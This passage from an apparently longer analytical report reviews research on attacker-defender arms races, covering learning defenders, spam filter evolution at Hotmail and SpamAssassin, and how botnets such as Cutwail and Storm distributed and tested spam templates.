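A defender that learns quickly from each attack also gives attackers more influence over what it learns. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a patient attacker who knows how the defender learns. He may accept a worse result now to mislead the defender and do better later. For example, a spammer might send weak spam for a month so that the filter learns to look for the wrong things. This is similar to poisoning, except that the attacker only has to choose his own inputs.

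Their remedy is for the defender to wait before using what it has seen. Suppose the attacker values a payoff one round from now at γ times the same payoff today, where γ is below 1, and can earn at most 1 per round. If the defender waits k rounds, a misleading move can bring the attacker at most γ^k/(1 − γ) in later gains. With γ = 0.9, that is 9 for a delay of one round but less than 0.1 for a delay of 44. The attacker then has little reason to do anything much worse than his best move for the current round. The defender can get a similar effect by updating only after each batch of data. The drawback is that the defender learns later, and it also needs a learning method that tolerates the small deceptions that remain worthwhile.

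This seems to contradict the exposure model, in which any extra delay gives attackers more time to use a shared trick. The better choice probably depends on the attackers. Misleading the filter takes effort from one spammer but benefits all of them, so members of a loose crowd have little reason to do it. A single large spam operation that expects to be in business for years has much more reason. Updating quickly therefore seems better against a forum of people who copy each other's tricks.

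Fast updates can also cause trouble for defenders. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many banks and loan applicants who adapt to one another, with the more profitable strategies spreading in each group. Moderate banks accept applicants who fake their information, while strict banks catch the fakers but also reject good applicants who have not put extra effort into their applications. Couto and colleagues report that when banks retrain faster, the population can end up with unqualified applicants faking their information without being caught.

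Such a state can last because no bank gains by changing. A repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 50. If 85% of applicants are good, a moderate bank that accepts everyone earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1 per applicant, even when every bad applicant fakes. A strict bank earns nothing, because the good applicants no longer bother to meet its standard. Faster banks probably reach this state more easily because they all become moderate before applicants have time to adapt to the strict ones.

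In another version, strict banks tell rejected applicants how they could qualify, and the two sides can cycle indefinitely, with neither ever winning. Banks relax, faking increases, banks become stricter, applicants go back to improving honestly, and then banks relax again. With the same payoffs and only half of the applicants good, the cycle runs around a point where 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of the bad applicants fake.

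Spammers cannot improve honestly as loan applicants can, so the cycles may not apply to spam. The calculation for the faking state still does. A mail provider loses customers if it blocks legitimate mail, and a provider that quickly adjusts its filter to keep customers happy may settle on letting some spam through.

### What a purely reactive defender can guarantee

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that under certain conditions, reacting to attacks works almost as well as planning ahead, though security experts often consider it the inferior strategy.

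The model represents a company's computer systems as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to the customer database. The defender divides a fixed budget among these steps, and the more it spends on a step, the more the attacker has to pay to use it. After each attack, the defender sees which steps the attacker took and moves some of the budget towards them. The defender starts out knowing none of the steps and learns of each one only when an attacker uses it, while the attacker may know the defender's whole strategy.

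Barth and colleagues compare this defender with a rival who knows the entire system from the start but has to choose one allocation and keep it. They prove that over T rounds the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds his profit against the best such rival by at most

B√(log n / 2T) + B(log n + m)/T,

where B is the budget, n is the number of steps, and m is the average of 1/w over all steps. The quantity w, a step's attack surface, measures how hard it is to defend. With 100 steps that all have w = 1, the excess is at most 21% of the budget after 100 rounds and 1.6% after 10,000.

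They prove a similar result for the attacker's return on attack, meaning his total rewards divided by his total costs. For any α > 0, this return is at most 1 + α times what he would get against the best fixed defence, provided that

T ≥ ((13/√2)(1 + 1/α)W)² log n,

where W is the sum of w over the steps with which an attack can begin. With 100 steps and a single way in with w = 1, the guarantee of staying within a factor of two takes about 1,560 rounds, and the guarantee of staying within 10% about 47,000. A defender who reallocated its budget once a day would need more than four years for the first and about 129 years for the second. These are worst-case figures, and a defender may well do better in practice. But Barth and colleagues also show that in some systems no reactive strategy can get within a small α in fewer than roughly 1/α² rounds, up to a constant factor.

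The number of rounds depends on how often the defender updates, so a faster defender gets there sooner. But the defender also has to update in the right way. Suppose an attacker has two equally good ways in and the defender has a budget of 1. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the way last used, the other is left open, and an attacker who alternates between them never meets any defense. If the defender split the budget evenly, the attacker would face a defense of 0.5 every time. Reacting immediately to every attack therefore works worse here than splitting the budget evenly and never reacting. Barth and colleagues advise defenders to take all past attacks into account, giving older ones less weight, and not to overreact to the latest.

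Their guarantee has several conditions:

- No single attack may be catastrophic, because the defender has to survive long enough to learn.
- The defender must be able to move its budget around without penalty.
- It must observe the attacks and see how each one worked.
- Spending must raise the attacker's costs gradually, so that the defender never closes a way in completely.

The guarantee allows for several attackers. Barth and colleagues show that attackers who act independently are mathematically equivalent to one attacker who chooses at random. Sharing knowledge should not break the guarantee either, since it already covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

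A spam filter meets some of these conditions reasonably well. One spam message rarely does lasting damage, and a provider can easily change the filter's weights. But the provider has trouble observing the filter's misses, because a message that gets through looks like legitimate mail until a recipient complains. A virus scanner also does worse on the first condition, since a single missed file can destroy a company's data. Moreover, the comparison is with the best fixed defence, which may itself be poor if attackers keep inventing new tricks, and then doing almost as well would be of little use.

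### How much each round of retraining achieves

The exposure model assumed that every fix works. Suppose instead that the defender deploys an update every day, but each has a 50% chance of stopping the current evasion. With 100 attackers and a spread time of one day, the typical attacker then has a working evasion 38% of the time instead of never. The defender would be equally exposed with perfect fixes and a two-day update time.

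In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) used a laboratory contest to measure how well retraining a classifier works as a defence. Their program disguises encrypted network traffic so that a classifier mistakes it for traffic from an allowed application. It is meant to get around censorship, so the defender is the censor. In each round, they trained a new version of the program and tested it on the current classifier. They then trained a new classifier on the original data and an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic, correctly labelled. They ran the same contest with three older methods. The table gives the percentage of disguised traffic that the classifier mistook for traffic from the intended application.

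| Times the classifier had retrained | NetGuise | Best of the older methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

The first retraining cut NetGuise's success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the next three cut it by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. If the gains kept shrinking at about that pace, evasion would level off a little below 40%, although four rounds are not much to extrapolate from. Wu and colleagues warn that training a classifier to catch the remaining cases would risk flagging more legitimate traffic. The success rate of the weakest older method fell from 18.4% to 4.5%, so how much a defender gains from retraining depends heavily on how varied the attackers' disguises are.

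Because the two sides took turns, the experiment does not test whether the faster side wins. Its results suggest that retraining more often would help this defender less and less. The defender may have done worse than it needed to because it trained each new classifier on disguised traffic from only the latest round. Barth and colleagues advise learning from all past attacks instead.

However, the conditions favoured the evader, because the program could see all of the first 30 packets of a connection before changing any of them, which is impossible with live traffic. When it had to decide how to change each packet before seeing the next, its average success rate on the same dataset was 33.2% before the classifier had trained on any disguised traffic. On a dataset of mobile traffic, the rate was only 5.6%.

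Wu and colleagues reduced evasion faster by letting the classifier examine more packets than by retraining it. Increasing the number from 30 to 50 cut evasion from 82.4% to 43.6% in one step, about the level reached after four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets, evasion fell to 26.1%, and the classifier remained about as accurate on ordinary traffic. However, the classifier took longer to reach a decision, and the program kept disguising only the first 30 packets, so it had no chance to respond to the change.

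## Spam filters at Hotmail and SpamAssassin

Spam filtering is the best-measured contest between attackers and classifiers outside the laboratory, because researchers have kept both old spam and old filters. The records from two filters are especially useful. Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, ran its filter on its own servers and could change it for every user at once. SpamAssassin is an open-source program that mail administrators install themselves, so anyone, including spammers, can read its rules.

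### From months to an hour at Hotmail

Microsoft researchers began building spam filters that learn from examples around 1997. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007), in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, recall that 20 users collected and labelled their own mail to train an early filter, which then stayed the same for many months. At first this worked well enough, and words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. As more providers used filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

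Hotmail later collected labels through a system called the Feedback Loop. Each day it picked one message at random from each volunteer's mail and asked the volunteer whether it was spam (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, 2004). Random selection gave Microsoft examples of legitimate mail as well as spam. It also avoided the bias of ordinary complaints, since people seem more likely to report spam that offends them. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day, and Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

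That hour is only the last part of the update time, because a new trick first has to turn up in the labelled mail. If volunteers return 30,000 labels a day, a trick used in one message in a thousand would yield about 30 labelled examples on its first day. A trick used in one message in a million would yield about one a month, even though it would appear in a thousand messages a day at a service that receives a billion. Spammers who keep a trick to themselves and use it sparingly may therefore escape even a filter that retrains very quickly.

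Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman tracked two tricks that spammers used to hide words from filters. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail contained ordinary letters written as numeric codes, which a mail program displays normally. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so the codes were a sign of spam. Spammers gave up the trick shortly after Hotmail and others began to detect it, and by 2004, 0% of the spam used it. The other trick split words with formatting that the reader never sees. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam using it rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

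This comparison is fairly good because both tricks were in use at the same service in the same year. The easily detected trick disappeared and the other spread, as one would expect if spammers watched their results. But two tricks are a small sample, and yearly figures cannot show how fast spammers reacted.

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that certain techniques had worked well on a wide range of old mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them. They do not say how many techniques this happened to or how much of the benefit was lost. Such a quick reaction is plausible because spammers could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages. A provider that can retrain its filter in an hour could respond well within a week, but developing a new kind of filter can take months of research.

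### Six releases of SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin adds up points like the toy filter in the first section, but it has hundreds of rules, for features such as an invalid date or a misspelt drug name. It usually treats a total above 5 as spam. Its developers add rules for new tricks and remove rules that no longer help, so an old release shows what spam looked like when they wrote it.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six old releases of SpamAssassin on the same 2.2 million spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 through trap addresses that should receive no legitimate mail. The researchers turned off the rules that consult blacklists because they could not reconstruct the lists' earlier contents.

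| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Each new release dropped between 26% and 53% of the previous release's rules. To see how new rules aged, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the rules introduced in each release matched the average message from each year. The count peaked around the year of the release and then fell, except for release 3.3.0, which had been out for less than a year when the data ended.

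Guerra and colleagues also worked out which SpamAssassin release had the most rules matching each message, this time counting all of a release's rules. Release 3.2.0 had the most for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every other release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compare it with, also did best on spam from the year before it came out. The researchers conclude that spammers start dropping their old tactics as soon as a release detects them.

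But spammers did not all change at the same time. In 2010 the newest SpamAssassin release was the best filter for 60% of the spam and version 3.2.0 for more than 15%, while even older releases were best for much of the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old bulk-mail software or still believed that old tricks worked. In the exposure model, every attacker learns of a new evasion after the same delay, but some spammers in this data apparently took years to change or never did.

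SpamAssassin's developers could be slow too. The first four releases flagged only 2% to 22% of one large group of messages, which made up 36% of the total. The last two flagged almost all of them. This kind of spam became the most common around 2004, so SpamAssassin's content rules took roughly three years to detect it reliably. Users were probably less exposed than this suggests, because the real program also consulted blacklists. In 2010 the same kind still made up almost half of all spam, although two releases in a row had detected it.

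### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb, who studied the same archive in 2006, borrowed two terms from biology: a spam technique goes extinct if senders abandon it once filters detect it, and coexists with the filters if it stays in use despite being detected. They examined 495 SpamAssassin tests and, according to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), found that 48% of the techniques had gone extinct, 13% coexisted with the filters, and 39% followed a mixed or irregular course.

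Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages that had reached mail servers in South Africa, and classed 51% of the spamming techniques as extinct and 31% as coexisting. These figures are hard to compare with Pu and Webb's. Irwin and Friedman used a newer version of SpamAssassin that kept fewer than half of the older version's tests, and they had to devise their own sorting method because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. The new method also counts a technique as extinct if it was absent throughout the study, so the 51% may include techniques that hardly anyone ever used.

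Guerra and colleagues compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. These are some of the largest changes they found.

| Feature of the spam | Release that added the rule | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 2.6.4 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2.4.3 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2.4.3 | 13% | 1% |
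| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2.6.3 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 3.2.0 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 3.3.0 | 1% | 8% |

Most techniques became rarer after detection. Of the ten that increased the most, half concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. These probably spread because spammers were moving to infected home computers, which often identify themselves in unusual ways. If so, the techniques were side effects of a cheap way to send mail, and spammers had good reason to keep using them even when filters detected them.

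Spam disguises that use web formatting became popular in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues regard this explanation as confirmed because SpamAssassin's rules against these disguises first appeared in release 3.0.0. But that release came out in mid-2004, about half a year after the decline began, so its rules cannot have started the decline, though other filters may have. At Hotmail, splitting words with formatting became more common between 2003 and 2004, so whether a trick seemed to be dying out may have depended on whose mail researchers examined.

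### Would the rules have aged anyway?

The main findings of the release study could arise even if spammers never reacted to the filter. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, mostly the common kinds. Guerra and colleagues estimate that a kind of spam had to reach about 10% of the total before SpamAssassin's developers wrote rules for it. If spam then changes for any reason, those rules will work better on old spam than on new spam.

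Suppose spammers have 100 tricks, and each has a one-in-five chance of being common in any given year, regardless of filters. This year 20 are common, and the developers write rules for those 20. Next year only about four of them will still be common. The other 16 or so will seem to have disappeared because of the new rules, even though spammers never reacted to the rules.

The before-and-after figures also fit this explanation. In the ten largest declines that Guerra and colleagues list, the technique started at 11% to 28% of spam, and in the ten largest increases it started at 1% to 3%. A technique that starts at 1% has little room to fall, and one that developers noticed near its peak will probably decline.

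Part of the sharp drop for release 3.2.0 may come from the way Guenter collected the spam. Wang, Irani and Pu found a large spike in 2006 in the same archive (*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, 2013). Guenter explained that one of his traps accepted mail for any name at its address and received more and more spam, most of it duplicates, so he later disabled it. If those duplicates matched many of the rules in 3.2.0, the release would have looked unusually good on 2006 spam and much worse on 2007 spam, even if spammers had changed nothing.

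Spam also changes when spammers switch products. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), treats this kind of concept drift separately from the arms race. In April 2003, for example, spammers sent enormous numbers of messages advertising playing cards with pictures of Iraq's "most wanted". The campaign soon ended, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful to filters.

Spam filters can do badly on mail from other collections even when evasion is impossible. In *A review of spam email detection* (2022), Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues trained filters on each of five public collections of mail from 2000 to 2010 and tested them on the other four. Naive Bayes filters, a common type, misclassified 0.9% to 4.5% of the mail in their own collection, but 6% to 49% of the mail in the others. The worst result came from a filter trained on mail from 2010 and tested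 on mail from 2000, whose senders cannot have been trying to evade it. Almost all of its errors were false positives on messages from a mailing list for linguists.

In these tests, the source of the mail often affected error rates more than its age did. A filter trained on a collection from 2002 to 2006, partly taken from public forums, misclassified 11% of a similar collection from 2010. It misclassified 24% of a 2006 collection whose legitimate mail came from employees of the energy company Enron.

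Publishing a rule on a known date is a better test of whether spammers react. Spammers can read a published SpamAssassin rule without sending any test messages, so those who follow the project should quickly abandon the trick it detects. SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason followed one such rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), on his blog, jmason.ie. The rule recognised an unusual way of marking the boundaries between parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the spam in the project's collection and none of the legitimate mail.

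The rule became public in May 2004 and was part of release 3.0.0, which Mason dates to mid-September of that year. Its share of matches stayed about the same for the four months before the release, then declined very slowly. A year after publication, it still caught a good portion of spam. Mason concluded that most spammers either did not or could not respond quickly to SpamAssassin. He guessed that many used pirated bulk-mail programs and so could not get updates, and that AOL's customers were a more attractive target than SpamAssassin's users. This is only one rule, and he picked it to show that a successful rule can last.

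If his guess about targets is right, his result is consistent with the one-week reaction at Hotmail. Spammers who get past a huge mail provider's filter reach millions of people, so they have good reason to keep testing it. They gain less from studying a program that runs on many small servers, each with its own settings. The same spammers may therefore react quickly to one filter and very slowly to another.

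### Progress or rotation

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that spam changes much more slowly than most people assume. He used SpamAssassin's rules to describe messages from Juntunen's personal collection. Juntunen (2004) put the collection at about 12,000 messages, while Guerra and colleagues say that Sullivan analysed 2,500. Sullivan then combined the rule matches into two measures. According to Guerra and colleagues, the measure that hardly changed over time held 70% of the information, and the one that did change held 16%.

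Montanaro (2004) was not convinced. He argued on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list that a useful filter has to catch more than 99% of spam, so describing 86% of what spam looks like is not nearly enough. Sullivan's method also probably understates change, because SpamAssassin's rules cannot detect a new trick until someone writes a rule for it.

Spam may not be getting harder to filter, even if it changes quickly. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman draw on the spam track of TREC, a series of public tests supported by the US government, which ran old and new filters on old and new mail. The filters did about as well on new mail as on old. But Goodman and colleagues also found that a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on spam only a few weeks older.

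Both results can be true. A filter needs fresh examples to recognise this month's tricks, but once trained on them it may catch those tricks about as well as an earlier filter caught the tricks of its own time. The 2007 paper could not establish whether spammers were making progress or only rotating from one technique to another.

Some evidence does suggest that spammers rotate their tactics. Wang and colleagues found that the share of spam containing web pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008. Guerra and colleagues found that in 2010 a growing share of spam was again the kind that release 3.2.0 detected best. They suggest that spammers may have realised that the newer release, 3.3.0, no longer caught an old tactic well. This is plausible, because 3.3.0 had dropped 253 rules.

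If spammers do rotate their tricks, old ones can work again on a defender who has forgotten them. Guerra and colleagues propose combining old and new filters, which agrees with Barth and colleagues' advice to learn from all past attacks. However, each old rule takes time to run and may cause false positives.

Other evidence suggests that spammers had to work harder. According to a SpamAssassin developer's notes on a talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, published by Apache (2004), the average spam message sent to Hotmail used 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. One trick, adding links to respectable websites, was absent in 2003 and appeared in 10% of spam a year later. Two samples a year apart do not establish a trend, though, and some of the increase may have come from a different mix of spammers, since advertisements for drugs like Viagra rose from 17% to 34% of spam.

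### Signals that are harder to change

Spammers can disguise a message in so many ways that Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman wondered whether content-based filters were too easy to defeat. Many researchers had turned to features that a sender cannot hide, above all the internet address of the computer that delivers the message. Many providers used blacklists, which temporarily block addresses known to send spam. Spammers cannot improve an address's reputation by changing the spelling of words in their messages.

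Spammers responded to blacklists by changing addresses. Most blacklists were updated hourly in 2007, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented infected home computers, which at least one supplier offered for $3 each per month. This is cheap but, unlike respelling a word, not free. Blacklists also cause false positives when a legitimate sender shares an address with a spammer or takes over one that a spammer has used.

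Sender reputation also makes sharing less useful to attackers. Anyone who hears of a spelling trick can use it until the filter changes, but a clean address gets blocked sooner as more people send spam from it. A spammer who finds one therefore has reason to keep it secret or sell it. Spammers who learn how to find clean addresses still bear the cost of getting their own.

An address can change hands, and a spammer can write any name in the "From" line. Two authentication systems, SenderID and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), help detect forged senders by letting the receiving server check whether a message came from its stated domain, such as a bank's. SenderID appeared in 2004, and by 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it.

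At first, spammers used SenderID more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and authenticated the mail they sent from them. Authentication cannot stop this, because it proves only where a message came from. But once a bank authenticates its mail, the filter can learn that the bank's domain has a good reputation, and neither impostors nor spammers with new domains can benefit from it.

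Providers also made content tricks harder to use by combining the learning filter with one that matches messages against known spam. A spammer then has to vary every copy, and each version must still get past the learning filter.

Providers still filter mail by its content, as Microsoft's 2026 rule about web addresses shows. But a filter that examines only the message has little evidence for detecting phishing mail like the kind Răileanu and Luca describe, where the harmful content is on a web page.

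## How spammers shared tools, tests and advice

Archives of spam show which tricks spammers used, but not where they got them. Researchers learned more about that by getting inside botnets, networks of infected computers that an operator controls remotely. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) cites a Symantec estimate that botnets sent about 88% of all spam in 2010.

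### Cutwail and its customers

Stone-Gross and colleagues studied Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. In August 2010 they identified 30 of its control servers and asked the hosting companies to shut them down. More than 20 went offline, and some companies gave the researchers access to 16 servers, which held databases, message templates, source code and a manual.

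One core group seems to have set up the servers and rented them to customers. The researchers could distinguish nine of them. Customers planned their mailings on a web page in Russian or English and could ask a support team for help. Other criminals infected the computers and charged for each installation.

Cutwail's customers did not need to know much about evasion. They wrote a template, similar to a form letter with blanks, and each infected computer (or bot) filled in the blanks differently for every message. Before a mailing, the server ran the template through its own copy of SpamAssassin, and the customer could keep changing it until it passed. These tests were free, and no mail provider could see them. As long as the operators kept their copy up to date, customers could react to new SpamAssassin rules, unlike the users of pirated programs whom Justin Mason had in mind. But passing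 SpamAssassin was weak evidence that a template would get past private filters such as Hotmail's.

Between 30 July and 25 August 2010, mail servers accepted 87.7 billion messages from Cutwail. The databases went back to June 2009 and recorded 1.7 trillion attempts, of which 30.3% succeeded. The true totals were probably higher, because the researchers had only one-half to two-thirds of the active servers.

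More than half of the errors came from addresses that did not exist, and 17% from blacklists. Only 3.5% of mail servers returned an error to the bots saying the content had been classed as spam. The operators therefore knew a good deal about their address lists but much less about whether content filters caught their messages, since these filters often act only after the server has accepted the mail.

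The bots also looked themselves up on several blacklists and reported the results. About 13% were on at least one list an hour after coming online, 46% after three hours, 75% after six and 90% after about 18. Even a blacklist that updates every hour cannot list a computer until someone has noticed spam from that computer.

### What forum members traded

Stone-Gross and colleagues also obtained a complete copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum that several Cutwail operators used. It had 1,929 registered users, who had written 35,423 posts and 11,638 private messages. To join, a newcomer needed referrals from three established members or a recommendation from two especially trusted ones. Moderators banned cheats, so the researchers think most advertised prices were genuine.

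| Goods or service | Price |
|---|---|
| One million email addresses | $25–50 |
| 1,000 infected computers in Asia | $13 |
| 1,000 infected computers in Europe | $35 |
| 1,000 infected computers in the United States | $125 |
| Sending one million messages | $100–500 |
| A botnet that can send 100 million messages a day | $10,000 a month |

A customer who used a rented botnet at full capacity would pay about $3.30 per million messages, at most a thirtieth of what someone else would charge to send them. Sellers usually offered a free trial first.

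Nearly all the forum activity that the paper reports is trade, though it also mentions an exchange of ideas. The forum's sections covered topics such as address lists, hosting, botnets and ways around CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated programs). Lists of recipients, like clean sending addresses, lose value when people share them. A list was worth less if another gang had recently used it, and Cutwail's most successful customers had lists that no other customer used.

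The forum is therefore strong evidence of a market, but only weak evidence that spammers taught each other techniques. They may still have done so, because Stone-Gross and colleagues focused on the economics, and the 35,000 posts could easily include advice they didn't report. But Cutwail customers could use the technique without learning it, because it came with the software they rented.

Spammers could also infer from the prices of email addresses which filters were hard to evade. Addresses at Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half as much as others, probably because these providers filtered spam better.

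### How Storm's templates reached its bots

Another botnet, Storm, suggests how quickly an operator could spread a new trick. For *On the Spam Campaign Trail* (2008), Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues ran 16 copies of Storm's software in a controlled environment for six weeks. Each bot requested work and received a template, word lists to fill it in, and about 1,000 addresses. It got its first instructions about four minutes after starting up, then sent an average of 152 messages a minute, so it would finish a batch in under seven minutes and request another. A new template could therefore probably reach most of the running bots within about ten minutes.

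The template spread very quickly, but only from one operator to machines he already controlled. To use it, other spammers would have had to buy it, work it out from the messages or rent the same botnet.

The researchers collected about 172,000 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct, and took this as a sign that the spammers were constantly adjusting them to get past filters. When Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues returned to the subject in *Spamcraft* (2009), with nearly a year of data, they found much less adjustment. Storm's pharmacy spam used almost 70,000 different templates in 241 days, but only 10 different message bodies. More than 99% of the differences in the headers came from a line ending in a number that kept increasing, like a timestamp. Nearly half of all campaigns used a single template. The bots varied the messages by drawing on long word lists, and this basic method stayed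 the same.

The web addresses in the messages changed more often. The pharmacy spam advertised 557 domains, and one blacklist listed each domain an average of 18 minutes after its first use. Yet Storm kept using each domain for an average of 5.6 days, so it was on the blacklist for more than 99% of that time. In Pu and Webb's terms, the domains coexisted with the blacklist. Continuing to use blacklisted domains was probably worthwhile for the spammers because many mail providers did not use that blacklist or used it inconsistently.

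Storm's operators also seem to have tested their messages on real filters. The 2008 study found one template that went to only four addresses, all at large email providers, and a modified version that went to the same four a few hours later. The follow-up found that nine of 188 mailings went to far fewer addresses than the rest. If these were tests, the operators used far fewer messages than the thousands Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker needed. However, there is no record of whether Storm's modified messages got through.

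### Whether the operators' advice worked

Cutwail's manual included advice on running a successful campaign. Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated it from Russian for *The Tricks of the Trade* (2014) and compared it with the records of 17 spammers from 2007 to 2010.

- Write messages that look like friendly personal notes.
- Remove addresses that do not exist, and spread the rest over many domains.
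- Infect computers with Pushdo, the installer that the developers themselves provided.
- Keep 2,000 to 3,000 bots online at once.
- Finish each mailing quickly, before filters have time to update.

The last of these shows that the operators thought about update time much as defenders do.

The manual backed up its advice with formulas, some of which were wrong. One gave the number of bots needed for a mailing as 1.2N/n, where N is the number of addresses in the mailing and n is the number each bot receives. With the software's default settings of 5,000,000 and 1,000, this gives 6,000 bots, at least twice the recommended number. Another formula divided a bot's sending speed by both the size of a message and the time needed to generate it. Since larger messages take longer to generate, doubling the size could cut the predicted speed to a quarter, when it should fall by half at most. Iedemska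 and colleagues suspect that the developers may have included the mathematics to look more professional.

To find which settings were linked to success, the researchers ranked mailings by the share of messages that mail servers accepted, leaving out nonexistent addresses. They then trained a classifier to tell the top tenth from the bottom tenth by their settings. The most useful settings were those for how often a bot tried again after a network error or a timeout, which the manual discouraged customers from changing. The length of the mailing and the number of bots made little difference, although the successful mailings used 3,458 bots on average and the failed ones 5,145. Successful spammers also had much shorter address lists, averaging 11 million addresses instead of 48 million, which fits the advice to remove bad addresses.

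The forum's prices were also a poor guide to which bots would send spam successfully. Computers in the United States cost almost ten times as much as those in Asia, but made up 8.6% of the bots in failed mailings and less than 1.3% in successful ones. A quarter of the bots in successful mailings were in India. Buyers may have wanted American computers for other purposes, such as stealing bank details.

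We can learn little about evasion from these results, because Iedemska and colleagues counted a message as a success once a mail server accepted it, even if a filter then put it in the spam folder. They could not test the advice about friendly messages, and a short mailing may well have helped against content filters without improving their measure. With only 17 spammers, the useful settings may just be the ones that a few experienced people preferred. Still, the manual is a reminder that attackers can share bad advice as easily as good, especially when the people giving it are also selling something.

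### What a shared template gives away

Messages from the same template have features in common, so a defender who collects enough of them can reconstruct the template. Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues did this in *Botnet Judo* (2010). They ran captured bots in a contained environment, intercepted the spam and used a program called Judo to generate a filter from it.

Judo first looks for stretches of text that occur in every message. It then has to decide whether the text between them comes from a fixed list of phrases or consists of random characters. Suppose the rarest phrase so far makes up a share f of m messages. If the list contained one more phrase that was at least as common, the chance of not having seen it yet would be at most

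(1/(1 + f))^m.

Judo treats the list as complete when this falls below 1%. With ten equally common phrases, f is 0.1 and Judo needs about 50 messages. With a hundred phrases, it needs about 460. Longer lists slow the defender down, but every phrase the spammer adds has to make sense to a reader.

Pitsillidis and colleagues first tested their method, Judo, on messages they generated from real Storm templates. For spam that contained web links, 50 messages were enough to produce a filter that caught every message for 99% of the templates. Spam promoting cheap shares was harder to filter because it was short, had no links and consisted entirely of long lists. Judo missed an average of 18% of it after 500 messages and 0.2% after 1,000.

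They then built filters from the output of a single live bot and tested them on spam from other bots in the same botnet. The table shows the percentage of spam that the filters missed, depending on how many unfamiliar messages Judo collected before generating a new filter.

| Botnet | 50 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.00% |
| Mega-D | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.92% |
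| Gheg | 0.88% | 1.13% | 3.56% |
| Rustock | 0.99% | 1.03% | 1.49% |

Collecting more messages made the results worse because all the spam from a new template got through while Judo was still collecting. The filters matched none of about a million legitimate messages. In an earlier test, some of the filters for Rustock produced false positives, at an average rate of up to 0.01% when they checked only the subject and body.

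Bots in these tests sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so Judo could collect 100 in less than a minute and 500 in about four. Writing the filter took another ten seconds at most. Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010) quotes Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse, as objecting that botnets had grown so large that even a one-minute delay left time for a very substantial campaign. In August 2010, mail servers were accepting more than two million messages a minute from the Cutwail botnet. But if a campaign sends steadily for two hours, a five-minute delay lets through only about 4% of its spam. The delay matters more for shorter campaigns, which made up 65% of Storm's, but a defender who took two hours to respond would block none of the spam in those.

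A general filter can do far worse on the same kind of spam. Pitsillidis and colleagues trained SpamAssassin's learning filter on over a thousand recent spam messages and tested it on 5,180 messages from the Waledac botnet. It gave 96% of them a score of 0 out of 100, meaning not spam at all, because those messages contained none of the words it had learned.

Judo achieved its low error rates against spammers who had no reason to evade it. It relies on a botnet using few templates at a time, so an operator who knew about it could respond by giving different bots different templates, though he would lose some of the convenience of writing just one. Judo also needs a working copy of the bot, which can be hard to get.

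### Botlab and the spam it could not trace

Some of the spam in Judo's tests came from Botlab, a monitoring system at the University of Washington. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues compared the output of captured bots with the spam that reached the university over 50 days in March and April 2008. Six botnets sent 79% of that spam, and one of them, Srizbi, sent 35%.

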